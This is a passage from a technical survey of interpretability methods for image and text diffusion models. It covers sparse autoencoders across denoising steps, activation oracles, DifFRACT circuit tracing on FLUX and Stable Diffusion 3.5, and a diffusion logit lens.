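Both points are largely right. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced factual recall by patching four models, including masked diffusion models, and found the same two important sites in all four, an early one at the subject's last token and a late one at the answer. Researchers who patch across long generations in ordinary models also meet the problems described here. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) patches activations from a correct run into a false one, at one layer and one generation step, to see whether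 the answer becomes correct. The same prompt sometimes produces a correct answer without patching, so the paper compares the result with the rate of correct answers from sampling again. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) patches along the written reasoning for 32 arithmetic word problems and checks that random activations don't produce the same improvement.

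Ordinary language models also run repeatedly, once per token, but most circuit work on them fixes the text so far and studies the next-token prediction, which takes a single pass. Text diffusion models allow something similar, because each denoising step produces predictions that researchers can study with the visible text held fixed. In looped and latent reasoning models, even the first written token depends on every loop or thought before it, so researchers can't study a complete prediction without also studying the repetition.

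## What can be decoded from an image diffusion model while it denoises?

An image diffusion model has no vocabulary for a lens to read into, but it does supply a readout of its own. At every denoising step, its output implies a guess at the finished picture. Write the noisy latent as a mixture of a clean one, $x_0$, and random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon.$$

Many models learn to predict the noise. Putting the prediction $\epsilon_\theta$ in place of $\epsilon$ and solving for $x_0$ gives the clean-image estimate:

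$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)}{\alpha_t}.$$

For a model that predicts a velocity, as FLUX.1 does, the estimate of the finished latent is $x_t - \sigma_t v_\theta(x_t, t, c)$, which is the result of replacing all the remaining steps with a single step. The decoder that turns the finished latent into pixels also works on this estimate, so anyone can watch the image become clearer during denoising.

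Early estimates are blurry because the model is trained to minimize squared error, and the guess that does this is the average of all the images the noisy latent could have come from. If a pixel is black in half of those images and white in the other half, the best guess is grey.

The estimate uses the output of the last layer, so researchers can use it to compare steps but, unlike a logit lens, not to see what a particular layer contributes. They also can't simply apply the last layer earlier, because the network's activations change shape between layers. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, the middle of the network works on an 8 × 8 grid with 1,280 numbers per cell, while the output is a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers per cell. Reading the activations inside a step requires a tool trained for the purpose, and most of those tools have been sparse autoencoders.

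### Dictionaries from a one-step model

Early work avoided the problem of time by studying a model that needs few denoising steps. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a distilled version of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) that can generate an image in one to four steps. Both models are U-Nets, which shrink the image grid in stages, process it at low resolution and enlarge it again. Skip connections carry detail from the shrinking stages to the enlarging ones. The prompt enters through transformer blocks in which each image position attends to the words.

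SDXL Turbo has 11 such blocks, and Surkov and colleagues picked the four that most influence the picture. They ran the model for a single step on 1.5 million captions and recorded each block's update (its output minus its input). Each image gave a 16 × 16 grid of vectors per block, for a total of 384 million vectors per block. Each SAE had 5,120 features and kept only the largest coefficients (160 in the best version). The loss was reconstruction error plus a term that revives features that have stopped firing.

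The features were tested on pairs of images generated from the same noise and nearly the same prompt, such as one for a cute little pig and one for a cute little bunny. A segmentation model outlined each animal. Features from one animal were then inserted into the run for the other, and some of the features already there were removed. Two learned metrics scored the result. CLIP similarity measured how well the new image matched the other prompt, and LPIPS measured how much the image had changed visually. For a given amount of change, SAE features produced a better match than individual neurons or whole activations in eight of nine kinds of edit. The exception was deleting an object, where the object often moved somewhere else instead of disappearing.

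These SAEs were trained only on one-step generation, yet they explained much of the variance at every step of four-step Turbo and of the original 20-step SDXL. One reason may be that a one-step model has to do everything in that step. Surkov and colleagues suggest that in SDXL Turbo an early block sets the composition and a late one adds colour, texture and style. In models that take many steps, a similar order appears across the steps.

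### Composition first, style later

*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) trained separate SAEs at the first, middle and last of 50 steps in Stable Diffusion v1.4, using the updates of three blocks on 200,000 captions. Each SAE had 5,120 features, with 10 or 20 active at a time. On activations computed with the prompt, the SAEs explained 37% to 65% of the variance.

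To name the features, they generated images from another 40,000 captions and had vision models outline and label every object. They gave a feature an object's name if the region where it fired overlapped the object's outline enough to meet an intersection over union (IoU) threshold of 0.5. IoU is the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together.

Once the features are named, they can be used at any step to predict the rough layout of the final image. For each noun in a new prompt, Tinaz and colleagues marked the positions whose active features had names with a similar meaning, then compared that region with the object in the finished image. The middle block's features gave an average IoU of about 0.26 at the first step, when the clean-image estimate still contained nothing recognisable. Accuracy levelled off by the middle of the run.

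An IoU of 0.26 is a loose fit, and typical positions could account for some of it, since the sky is usually at the top whatever the noise. The interventions are stronger evidence. To move an object into one quadrant of the picture, Tinaz and colleagues added the object's feature directions $f_c$ to the block's update $\Delta_{ij}$ at positions inside the quadrant and subtracted them everywhere else:

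$$\tilde\Delta_{ij} = \begin{cases} \Delta_{ij} + \beta \sum_c f_c & \text{inside the quadrant} \\ \Delta_{ij} - \sum_c f_c & \text{outside it.} \end{cases}$$

To change the style, they added a single feature, such as one for a cartoon look, at every position. They tried both in the early, middle and final stages of generation:

| Stage of the intervention | Object ends up in the chosen quadrant | Image moves towards the style | Average gain in CLIP similarity | Visual change (LPIPS) |
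|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

Chance on the quadrant test is 25%, so layout could still be changed early but was almost fixed by the middle stage. The style percentages understate the differences between stages because any increase in similarity, however small, counted as a success. The gain in similarity shows those differences more clearly, since it was three times as large in the middle stage as in the early or late stage. Early style edits changed the image a lot, mostly by rearranging it, while late edits changed only fine texture.

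The layout comparison varied edit strength as well as timing. The strength setting $\beta$ was 4,000 early, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end, so the middle edits may have failed partly because they were weaker. But even at that strength they distorted the image without moving the objects, and in one example a teacup turned into a book when the edit was meant to move the existing book. Stronger edits might only have distorted the image more. The timing is also coarse, since the early stage covered the first 40% of diffusion time.

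A different kind of experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5 supports the same order. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* describes changing the prompt partway through generation, for instance from a cat to a tiger. Later switches changed the image less. In the most affected images (those at the 90th percentile), the edited region differed from the original by an LPIPS of 0.63 when the switch came at step 9 of 50, 0.40 at step 19, 0.15 at step 29, and only 0.04 at step 39.

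### Giving the dictionary a sense of time

Separate SAEs for separate steps work well for describing each step but leave a pile of unrelated dictionaries. *TIDE* instead trains one dictionary per layer for all the steps and supplies it with the time. It studies PixArt, a diffusion transformer with 28 layers. Its step-dependent adjustment of an activation $x$ is

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x \cdot (1 + \text{scale}_t) + \text{shift}_t.$$

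The adjustment starts from the diffusion model's own settings for the same purpose, and the rest is a standard SAE that keeps the largest coefficients, with up to 73,728 features. Its loss penalises reconstruction errors in squared distance and in direction, deviation from a target number of active features, and change from one step to the next. The training data came from 80,000 captioned images with added noise, not from the trajectories the model follows when it generates images.

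The time adjustment helped a little. On held-out data it reduced the squared error from 0.0123 to 0.0102 and raised the cosine similarity between original and reconstruction from 0.935 to 0.944. Training on a random sixteenth of each image's positions raised the similarity more, to 0.962, with no time adjustment at all. (The same kind of adjustment reappears in the transcoders of *DifFRACT* (2026), which belong with circuit tracing.)

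A dictionary like this still encodes each step on its own. Residualized temporal SAEs take in the whole trajectory at once, so that one feature describes a course over time. The obvious way to build one is to string together the activations from several steps and train on the long vector. The trouble is that neighbouring activations are much alike, and the SAE would use up its features on content that simply carries over. So the method first removes the predictable part. A linear rule predicts each activation from the previous one, and the SAE sees only the remainder:

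$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\, a_{i-1} + b_i).$$

Suppose one entry of the activation is 2.0 and the rule predicts 1.8 for the next recorded step. If the entry turns out to be 1.9, the remainder is 0.1. The SAE's input is the first activation followed by all the remainders, $[a_0, r_1, \dots, r_5]$, after some rescaling. To recover a feature's direction at every step, the researchers run its decoder entries $u_i$ through the same rule:

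$$\phi_i = W_i\, \phi_{i-1} + u_i.$$

A feature that enters at the third recorded step therefore persists afterwards, but its direction can turn as the trajectory goes on.

The experiments recorded one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six points in a 50-step run. The 50,000 images, with 64 positions each, gave 3.2 million trajectories. The SAE had 3,840 features, about 50 of them active per trajectory, and a loss similar to the one for SDXL Turbo. The linear rule alone explained 67% of the variance at the later points, so most of an SAE's input at those points would indeed be carried over from earlier points. With that part removed, 64% of the features concentrated at least three fifths of their action on a single transition between recorded points, compared with only 4% in an SAE trained on the raw trajectories.

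The prompt switch can test whether the features encode when a change happened, because the time of the switch is known. The researchers encoded each image with and without the switch, then trained a simple classifier on the difference between the two sets of coefficients to predict at which of four points the switch occurred. They used 290 pairs of prompts, or 1,160 examples, and chance accuracy is 25%.

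| Type of SAE | One feature spans all steps | Switch located, all features | Switch located, best five features | Variance explained, activations | Variance explained, remainders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residualized, whole trajectory | Yes | 45% | 40% | 47% | 31% |
| Raw, whole trajectory | Yes | 31% | 33% | 58% | 18% |
| Residualized, separate for each step | No | 63% | 42% | 44% | 33% |
| One dictionary shared by all steps | Yes | 35% | 32% | 53% | 20% |

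The separate SAEs do best when the classifier uses all the features, but only because each feature belongs to one step, so a change in a feature identifies the step. With five features, that advantage nearly disappears. The residualized SAE reconstructs the raw activations less well than the raw SAE does because it concentrates on change.

Earlier switches change the image more, so a classifier could do well just by measuring how much the coefficients moved. Scaling every difference to the same length removed that information. Accuracy then rose to 54% with the residualized SAE and fell to 27%, about chance, with the raw one. A classifier on the activations themselves reached 60%.

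The result is less clear for a second model, the diffusion transformer DiT-XL/2. The researchers switched the class of object the model was drawing at one of three points. The residualized SAE located the switch 80% of the time, against 51% for a *TIDE*-style dictionary. But a classifier given only the total size of the change did better than either, with about 85% for the residualized SAE and 90% for the *TIDE*-style dictionary. The timing information is real in both models, but in the transformer the size of the change captures most of it. When the classifier was given five features with the size removed, the two dictionaries performed equally well.

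Knowing when a feature changed also doesn't establish what it means. A classifier using five features scored 0.513 at identifying what kind of edit the new prompt had made, where chance is 0.5. Steering images with the residualized dictionary worked about as well as steering with the others.

### Asking a language model about the activations

Someone has to name the entries in a feature dictionary. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) instead trains a language model to take the diffusion model's activations directly and answer questions about the image it will produce. The trained model is called a Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle, after earlier "activation oracles" that answer questions about language models' internals.

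The researchers studied Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a transformer with 24 blocks, running for 28 steps. Its activations at one block and step form a grid of 1,024 vectors. A small convolutional network compresses these to 64 vectors of the right size for Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. These vectors replace 64 placeholder tokens in the language model's prompt, followed by a question in ordinary language. Training adjusts the convolutional network and a set of add-on weights in the language model so that the language model answers correctly. The researchers used 500,000 image prompts and about 2.5 million questions, and trained separate oracles for steps 6, 13 and 21.

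Some questions were about things the prompt states, such as what a person is repairing when the prompt mentions a bicycle. The others were about details the prompt leaves open. For example, the prompt "capital letter a" doesn't specify a colour, so the oracle has to identify the one the image model generates.

For the test, Yamamoto and colleagues used 1,000 new prompts with 3,000 questions of each kind. GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial language model, compared the answers with reference answers. It had also written the training questions, so it might have favoured answers in its own style. The researchers therefore repeated the step-6 test with a different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the two agreed on at least 90% of the oracle's answers. With the second judge, the scores were:

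| Input besides the question | Correct, details stated in the prompt | Correct, details left open |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.2% | 35.9% |
| Activations from mismatched examples | 22.2% | 37.5% |
| Picture decoded from the clean-image estimate, given to a vision-language model | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| The matching activations | 55.3% | 66.6% |

The first two rows measure guessing. The wording of the question is enough to guess more than a third of the open details, even after the researchers removed questions that GPT-5.6 Luna could answer confidently without seeing anything. So about 30 of the oracle's 67 points come from the activations.

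The oracle could also guess in a subtler way, by recovering the prompt from the activations and then making up a plausible picture. To check this, Yamamoto and colleagues gave the prompt to an ordinary language model, and gave both the prompt and the decoded picture to a vision-language model. As expected, each model got 80% to 90% of the details stated in the prompt right, but the oracle was more accurate than both on details the prompt left open.

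That doesn't fully settle the question, because the oracle had trained on hundreds of thousands of Stable Diffusion 3.5 images and the two comparison models hadn't. It could have learned that this image model tends to make capital letters green. A stricter test would generate several images from the same prompt with different starting noise and check whether the answers follow the individual image. The comparison with the clean-image estimate has the same weakness. The vision-language model had no special training on blurry, half-finished pictures, so some of the 23-point gap at step 6 may come from the oracle's training rather than from information missing in the estimate.

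If the sampler adds no new noise along the way, the prompt and starting noise fully determine the final image, so a powerful enough decoder could work it out from the input alone by repeating the model's computation. The success of an 8-billion-parameter decoder is therefore weaker evidence that the image is "already there" in the image model than the success of a short list of features would be.

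Yamamoto and colleagues have causal evidence that the oracle picked up something the image model uses. The whole chain is differentiable, so they could train add-on weights for the image model to make the oracle give a chosen answer, such as that the picture is a pencil sketch. With only small overall changes to the image allowed, 41% of the pictures took on the desired attribute, compared with 16% to 17% for both Concept Sliders, an established method, and the same training through the vision-language model. If the oracle had relied on irrelevant quirks, the training would have changed its answers without changing the pictures in the intended way.

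Yamamoto and colleagues also used the oracle as the metric for attribution patching with integrated gradients. Tracing the finished picture back to a component at step 6 normally requires sending gradients through all the later steps. The oracle's output is available at step 6, so the gradient only has to pass through part of one step. They scored 1,375 components this way, took the 32 with the highest scores for an attribute, and replaced their outputs with those from a second image that differed in that attribute. The picture took on the second image's value for the attribute 86% of the time, compared with 60% when the scores came from the vision-language model and 13% for random components. Because the swaps lasted for all 28 steps, they confirm that the components matter for the attribute but not that they matter at step 6 in particular.

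The oracle's accuracy over time fits the earlier results on composition and style. It answered questions about layout, lighting and viewpoint nearly as accurately at step 6 as at step 21, but became much more accurate on texture, clothing and colour at later steps. A low score at step 6 could mean either that the information wasn't there yet or that the oracle couldn't extract it.

### Does a feature mean the same thing at two steps?

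We can't answer this directly with separate SAEs such as Tinaz and colleagues'. A shared dictionary gives a feature the same direction at every step, but the image model could still use that direction for different things at different steps.

Surkov and colleagues compared the full set of SAE coefficients at neighbouring steps and found that they soon became very similar and stayed so for most of the run. This is encouraging, but similar activations will produce similar coefficients whatever the features mean. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, assuming no change over ten steps explains 57% of the variance. *TIDE*'s loss also penalises change between steps, so any apparent stability in its features may come from the training.

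*SharedSAE* has a somewhat better test. For each of eight concepts, it identifies the ten features that best distinguish prompts with the concept from prompts without it, then repeats the search over a shifted window of denoising steps. The two lists had an average overlap of 0.735 (shared features divided by all features on either list), so eight or nine of the ten features usually stayed. Changing the random seed altered the lists more, giving an overlap of 0.525. The same features therefore tend to go with the same concept as denoising proceeds, but the activity connected with a concept moves from an early block of the network to later ones.

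Other results suggest that the coding drifts over longer stretches of denoising. Yamamoto and colleagues' oracles worked at steps near the one they were trained on but lost accuracy at distant steps. In Tinaz and colleagues' maps, the region assigned to "church" covered the whole building at the middle step but left out the doors and windows by the last step, probably because more specific features had come to represent them. A person could reasonably label both versions "church", even though they don't cover the same parts of the building.

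The stages differ most clearly in what their features do to the image. Tinaz and colleagues matched features across their separate SAEs by the meaning of their labels. Adding the "cartoon" feature in the middle of the run made the image look like a cartoon. Adding the matching feature at the start rearranged the scene without changing its style, at every strength they tried. Either the match was wrong or the same concept has different effects at different times. Repeating the experiment with a shared dictionary, one stage at a time, would rule out a bad match.

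## Can circuits be traced inside an image diffusion model?

A feature dictionary can show that a "cat eyes" feature is active at some step, but not which prompt words and earlier features activated it. Explaining that requires a circuit, which includes the connections between components, but most research on image models has identified only the components.

*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) adapted causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to image diffusion and tested the U-Net one layer at a time. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) repeated the test on more models. In most of them, the layers that mattered for a visual attribute were spread across the U-Net, though in SDXL only about 5% of the layers had an effect. Yamamoto and colleagues' ranking of 1,375 components is much finer-grained, but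 it does not include edges between the components.

### Circuits without connections

Roy (2025) claims more in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Diffusion Models: Circuit-Level Analysis and Causal Validation*. Roy trained a 262-million-parameter U-Net with some attention layers on small pictures of faces, 2,000 computer-generated and 2,000 photographs. The paper measures how widely each attention head spreads its attention (its entropy) and how much the denoising error rises when a whole group of layers is removed. It also gives each layer a "complexity" score, the product of the standard deviation, range and sparsity of its activations.

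None of these measurements identifies a connection. Roy labels heads with functions such as edge detection and texture analysis, but did not remove individual heads to see whether edges or textures got worse, and acknowledges that this test remains to be done. Roy did remove layers, and found that removing the middle layers raised the error by 154%, while removing the early encoder layers raised it by 24%. But the middle of a U-Net is a bottleneck, as Roy notes, so removing it would do severe damage whatever circuits it contained.

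The comparison between the two kinds of face is weaker still. Roy reports "fundamental algorithmic differences" in how the models process them, but across five training runs the ratio of the two complexity scores averaged 1.01, with a 95% interval from 0.90 to 1.10, which includes 1, or no difference. Some effect sizes also don't match the data reported with them. Average attention entropy is 4.110 for one kind of face and 4.113 for the other, with a spread of about 0.09 in each. Dividing the difference by the spread gives an effect size of about 0.03, but Roy lists 0.60. The design supports the modest conclusion that this small model's accuracy depends on some groups of layers more than on others.

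### Making one denoising step linear

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) adapts circuit tracing, a method for language models that builds graphs connecting transcoder features, to image diffusion models. Most of the experiments use FLUX.1[schnell], a version of FLUX.1 that makes an image in four steps. The model's first 19 blocks are double-stream blocks, in which the prompt and the image have separate residual streams and MLPs and exchange information only through attention. The next 38 are single-stream blocks, which process both together. A 512 × 512 image takes up 1,024 positions, and the prompt takes up 512.

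Mazur and colleagues trained one transcoder for each stream in each of the first 16 blocks, 32 in all, each with 49,152 features. Each transcoder uses the denoising time to rescale and shift its input, as *TIDE*'s SAEs do. To test whether this helped, they retrained the transcoders of two blocks without the denoising time. This made almost no difference in the image stream. In the text stream, the error doubled at layer 6, and the transcoder at layer 12 needed 109 active features instead of 23 to reach the same error. One might expect the opposite, since the image is what changes from noise to a clean picture. Perhaps the noise level can be inferred from an image patch but not from a word in the prompt, but the experiment can't show whether this is the reason.

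They also compared transcoders at three blocks with SAEs of the same design trained on the outputs of the same MLPs. For a given number of active features, the transcoders' error was about the same or slightly lower, so they made it possible to trace connections through the MLP without losing accuracy.

A graph splits the value of one target into contributions from earlier features. The target is a single transcoder feature at one position and one denoising step, for one prompt. The contributions add up only if everything between the earlier features and the target is linear. Otherwise, the effect of one feature depends on which others are present, so its contribution has no definite size. Three parts of the network aren't linear, and each needs its own treatment.

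The transcoders replace the MLPs. Once the list of active features is fixed, a transcoder's output is a sum of directions, but it doesn't match the MLP's output exactly. When Mazur and colleagues replaced all 32 MLPs and generated images for 512 prompts, the final latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the originals, and the images had much the same compositions with different fine detail. For tracing, they therefore record each transcoder's error on the prompt and add it back. The error becomes a node in the graph, representing a contribution that no feature explains.

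Normalisation divides the stream by its standard deviation, which depends on every entry. Doubling every contribution to the stream would leave the normalised result unchanged, so a fixed linear rule can't describe normalisation. The method therefore keeps the divisor at its value from the real run.

Attention multiplies its weights by the content it moves between positions, and both depend on the stream. Holding the weights at their recorded values makes attention a weighted sum of that content with fixed weights. This gives text-to-image edges a clear meaning, because the weights specify the share of each word's content that reaches each patch.

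With all three in place, the contribution of a source feature to the target is

$$A = z\,(g \odot \mathrm{gate})^{\top} f_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $z$ is the source's activation, $f_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the stream, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The gate is a set of multipliers that FLUX applies to each MLP's output and that stay constant within one step. The gradient $g$ describes how the target responds to a change in the stream just after the source's block. If a text feature for "cat" has an activation of 3 and each unit of it raises the target by 0.4, its edge to the target has a weight of 1.2. The gradient doesn't pass through the MLPs in between, so an edge measures only the direct route. A route through another feature appears as two edges.

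Before small edges are dropped, the contributions of all features, errors and inputs, plus a constant, add up exactly to the target's value (taken before negative values are set to zero). The formula is closely related to attribution patching, but it avoids that method's curvature error because the stand-in model is linear. The sum is exact only for this stand-in, and only on the input that produced the recorded values. In the original model, changing a feature also changes the attention weights and the divisors.

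### Growing the graph and cutting it down

One backward pass finds every direct source of the target. Each of those sources has sources of its own, and with over a thousand positions, tracing them all would take too many passes. So the method expands the graph greedily. It scores each unexpanded feature it has found by the strength of its edges into expanded nodes, weighted by how strongly those nodes influence the target. It then expands the 50 highest-scoring features and repeats, up to 1,000 backward passes. A graph typically takes about 40 minutes on one H100 data-centre GPU. Features still unexpanded after the last pass go into a second kind of error node.

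The median raw graph for an image feature has 10,356 nodes, because the same source appears at many positions. Merging the positions reduces this to about 900 nodes. It also hides cancellation, because a feature that raises the target by 2 from one patch and lowers it by 2 from another gets an edge of zero. Pruning then keeps the features that carry 80% of the influence and the edges that carry 98% of what remains. These limits apply to each stream separately, since otherwise pruning could remove a whole region of one stream. A typical pruned image-feature graph has 310 nodes and about 16,000 edges, which is still a lot to read, so the researchers group related features by hand before they form a hypothesis.

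These graphs are also incomplete. When the target is a text feature, the named features in the pruned graph account for 84% of its value. When the target is an image feature, they account for 46%, error nodes for 30% and the raw inputs for 12%. Thresholds and pruning removed the rest.

Mazur and colleagues checked the graphs against the original model. For each of 86 graphs, they took the 30 most influential features, removed them from the model one at a time, each at a single position, and measured how much the other 29 changed. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes averaged 0.68 for graphs of image features and 0.55 for graphs of text features, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. A related test on a language model gave 0.72. So the graphs order the connections reasonably well. But the test compares only the sizes of changes, so it doesn't check whether a feature predicted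 to lower another actually does.

### What frozen attention leaves out

With the attention weights frozen, a graph can show information moving from a word to a patch but not why it went to that patch, which is the main thing to explain for some tasks.

Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained small diffusion transformers from scratch to draw two coloured shapes in a given arrangement, such as a red square above a blue circle. In one version, described in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, each word of the prompt entered as a fixed random vector plus a code for its position. They found an attention head in layer 2 of this version that matches relation words to places on the canvas. For "above", the match is strongest at the top and weakens smoothly further down. This marks where the first object should go, and a head in layer 4 then connects each object's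 patches to its shape word. Cutting the layer-2 head off from the relation words reduced the share of images with the right arrangement from 67% to 33%. Cutting the layer-4 head off from the object words lowered shape accuracy from 90% to 76%.

*DifFRACT* records that matching of words to places and holds it constant. Its graphs on FLUX contain text features for "left" and "right", and altering a pair of them moved the red object to the right half of the picture in 85% of images. But Mazur and colleagues found no clearly interpretable spatial features in the image stream. In FLUX, too, the attention weights may determine where objects go, though nobody has shown this.

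A head-level circuit can depend heavily on the rest of the system. When Wang, Fan and Pan used T5, a pretrained text encoder that blends neighbouring words' meanings, their models took both the relation and the objects' attributes from a single word. Adding one filler word to the prompt made accuracy collapse. Their search averages the attention maps over the denoising steps, so it doesn't follow a computation from one step into the next, and neither does a graph from *DifFRACT*.

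### From the prompt to the picture

What a graph for a single step can do is stand beside the graphs for the other steps. Mazur and colleagues took 20 pairs of a prompt and an image feature and traced each at all four steps, which gave 80 graphs. They then measured how much of the total attribution came from sources in the image stream, with the rest coming from the text stream. Later they repeated this on FLUX.1[dev], which takes 50 steps, and on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which takes 40, at matching noise levels:

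| Noise level | FLUX.1[schnell] | FLUX.1[dev] | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure noise) | 10% | 22% | 9% |
| About 0.75 | 71% | 80% | 31% |
| About 0.5 | 89% | 89% | 44% |
| About 0.25 | 95% | 94% | 64% |

On FLUX.1[schnell], the image share rose for all 20 targets, and edges between the two streams fell from 15% of the total to 2%. A low image share is expected at the start, when the image is pure noise. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium shifts in the same direction, but only about halfway. Yamamoto and colleagues used a different method and found the same trend in that model, with attention heads contributing less through prompt words at later steps.

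The two groups agree less about where the late computation happens. In Yamamoto and colleagues' scores for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the first block's MLP ranked near the top for every attribute, increasingly so as denoising went on. In Mazur and colleagues' graphs of layer-12 features in the same model, the first two blocks supplied almost none of the late edges from the image stream. Both results could be correct, because the first measure scores the difference between two prompts, while the second counts edges into a single feature.

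To test whether the prompt really stops mattering, Mazur and colleagues intervened on the text-stream features for "cat" on 12 prompts with three seeds each. They multiplied the features' activations by −30, which reverses their sign and makes them thirty times as large, whereas multiplying by zero would only delete the features. Intervening at steps 0 and 1 removed the cat from 72.2% of the 36 images, while intervening at steps 2 and 3 removed it from none.

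This is good evidence that the text features act early, but "image-driven" steps can still depend on the prompt. By step 2, the latent already contains a rough cat that came from the prompt. In a graph for step 2, that cat counts as image input because the graph can't be used to trace it back to the word. The shift therefore shows when the network stops using the prompt directly, but the prompt's indirect influence could be as large as before.

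### Do the graphs pick better features to change?

The most demanding tests check whether a graph can be used to correct the model. FLUX tends to draw a stop sign in red even when the prompt asks for a white one. In the graph of an image feature for red, features on the words "stop sign" strengthen the red feature and features for the requested colour weaken it, but the strengthening effect is often larger. Suppressing the red feature alone fixed a minority of images, while suppressing it together with three text features from its graph fixed 26 to 30 out of 30 images on each of three prompts.

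Changing four features could beat changing one for reasons that have nothing to do with the graph. Mazur and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison, in which every method suppressed the red feature plus three others and only the choice of those three differed. It covered eight prompts with 30 seeds each, and all the suppressed features had a multiplier of −80. An annotator who didn't know which method had produced an image labelled the results:

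| How the three extra features were chosen | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature alone | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt's words | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| From the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's 5.4-point lead in success over co-activation, a simple rule that needs no graph, isn't statistically significant. The graph's features also destroyed fewer objects, but when a vision-language model relabelled the images, that advantage shrank from 7.9 points to 2.5 and was no longer significant. The graph's features destroyed about 33 objects in total, and 30 of those came from one prompt, a blue strawberry, where they destroyed the object on all 30 seeds. A strawberry without red may no longer be recognisable.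 The comparison also slightly favours the graph, because three of the eight prompts are the ones on which its features had already worked.

The graph's advantage was clearer on the other two models. Among images that were red without intervention, its features produced the requested colour in 82% of cases on FLUX.1[dev], compared with 63% for co-activation. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the rates were 66% and 41%. The graph's features also destroyed fewer objects on both models, but still destroyed a third of them on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Only the vision-language model labelled these images.

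Graphs can also suggest features that a search by activation would miss. For a baseball bat, the obvious features are those that respond to the words "baseball bat". The graph also pointed to context features, which respond to words such as "batter" and "glove". Suppressing the context features left a plain stick in 87.5% of images, compared with 27.1% for the obvious features, according to three annotators who didn't know which condition each image came from. By the vision-language model's ratings, the first figure was only 37.5%, because the model labeled many of the sticks as clear bats. Suppressing the context features still had the larger effect by both ratings.

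Negative edges are harder to verify. In the graph of a cat feature, one text feature that responds to the word "dog" has many negative edges, so it may keep cats out of pictures of dogs. Inverting this text feature on dog prompts never produced a cat. Suppressing the dog features produced one cat in 36 images, and doing both turned the dog into a cat in 36% of the images. The combined test used weaker settings than the separate tests, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the negative edges reflect a real effect.

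With multipliers as large as −80, an intervention might damage an image without revealing what the feature normally does. One control addresses this using a feature for reflections in water, which had a single dominant source in its graph. Inverting that source with a multiplier of −30 removed or weakened the reflection in 44 of 85 images, and the water's surface stayed intact in 38 of those. Applying the same multiplier to two features from the same layer that ranked far lower in the graph changed none of the 85 images.

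Some interventions failed. On prompts such as "a room without a cat", the text stream contains features for emptiness, but amplifying them left the cat out of only 12.5% of images, compared with 8.75% when there was no intervention. These features therefore seem to have little effect on the picture. Suppressing the cat features removed the cat from every image.

### One feature at one step

Mazur and colleagues found their case studies through an exploratory search, in which they looked at about 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs, and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis. They didn't select graphs by whether the intervention worked, and they tested most hypotheses on many prompts, which limits the selection bias. But the accuracy figures come from 86 graphs of these same chosen targets, so the figures may not hold for a feature picked at random. The team repeated only the colour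 test and the comparison across steps on other models.

A graph explains why one feature had a particular value at one position and one step, not why the image looks as it does. In FLUX, a graph covers 16 of the 57 blocks. The effect of every intervention passes through the other 41 before it reaches the image, including all the single-stream blocks, where text and image share the same weights. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium runs both with and without the prompt at every step, but a graph covers only the run with the prompt.

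No edge connects one step to the next. The update between steps would be easy to model, since the sampler just subtracts a multiple of the network's output from the latent. The obstacle is those 41 blocks, which lie between the last feature a graph can contain and that output, so a graph for step 0 stops well short of where a graph for step 1 begins. Joining the two would take transcoders for the remaining blocks, including 38 for the single-stream blocks, which Mazur and colleagues lacked the resources to train. Even then, the attention weights would be frozen separately at each step, so the joined graph would miss any influence that an early feature has on where the model attends later. Text diffusion has the same gap, and *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) lists activation patching across denoising steps among its open questions.

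## What does the logit lens show inside a text diffusion model?

A text diffusion model, unlike an image model, has a vocabulary, so a researcher can apply the logit lens to any of its layers. The readings depend on the denoising step as well as the layer, so the lens can show at which layer and step a word first becomes readable.

Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, call this the Diffusion Logit Lens. They built it partly to choose layers for the sparse autoencoders that they use for steering. At layer $\ell$ and step $t$, they decode the residual stream at each position into its top token,

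$$\hat y_t^{\ell} = \arg\max\; W_U\, h_t^{\ell},$$

and measure agreement, the share of positions where this token matches the finished text. Plotted against layer and step, agreement forms a surface that shows where and when the text becomes readable.

### Fitting the lens to four models

Zhou and colleagues tested LLaDA, Dream and two much smaller research models, MDLM and SEDD. The two small models each have 124 million parameters and use GPT-2's architecture. They were trained on the same text but with different losses.

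In both small models, the last stage of the network also receives the noise level, which is roughly the share of masked positions. It normalises the stream, rescales and shifts it by amounts that depend on the noise level $\sigma$, and only then applies the output matrix:

$$\text{logits} = W_U\big[\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h)\,(1 + \text{scale}_\sigma) + \text{shift}_\sigma\big].$$

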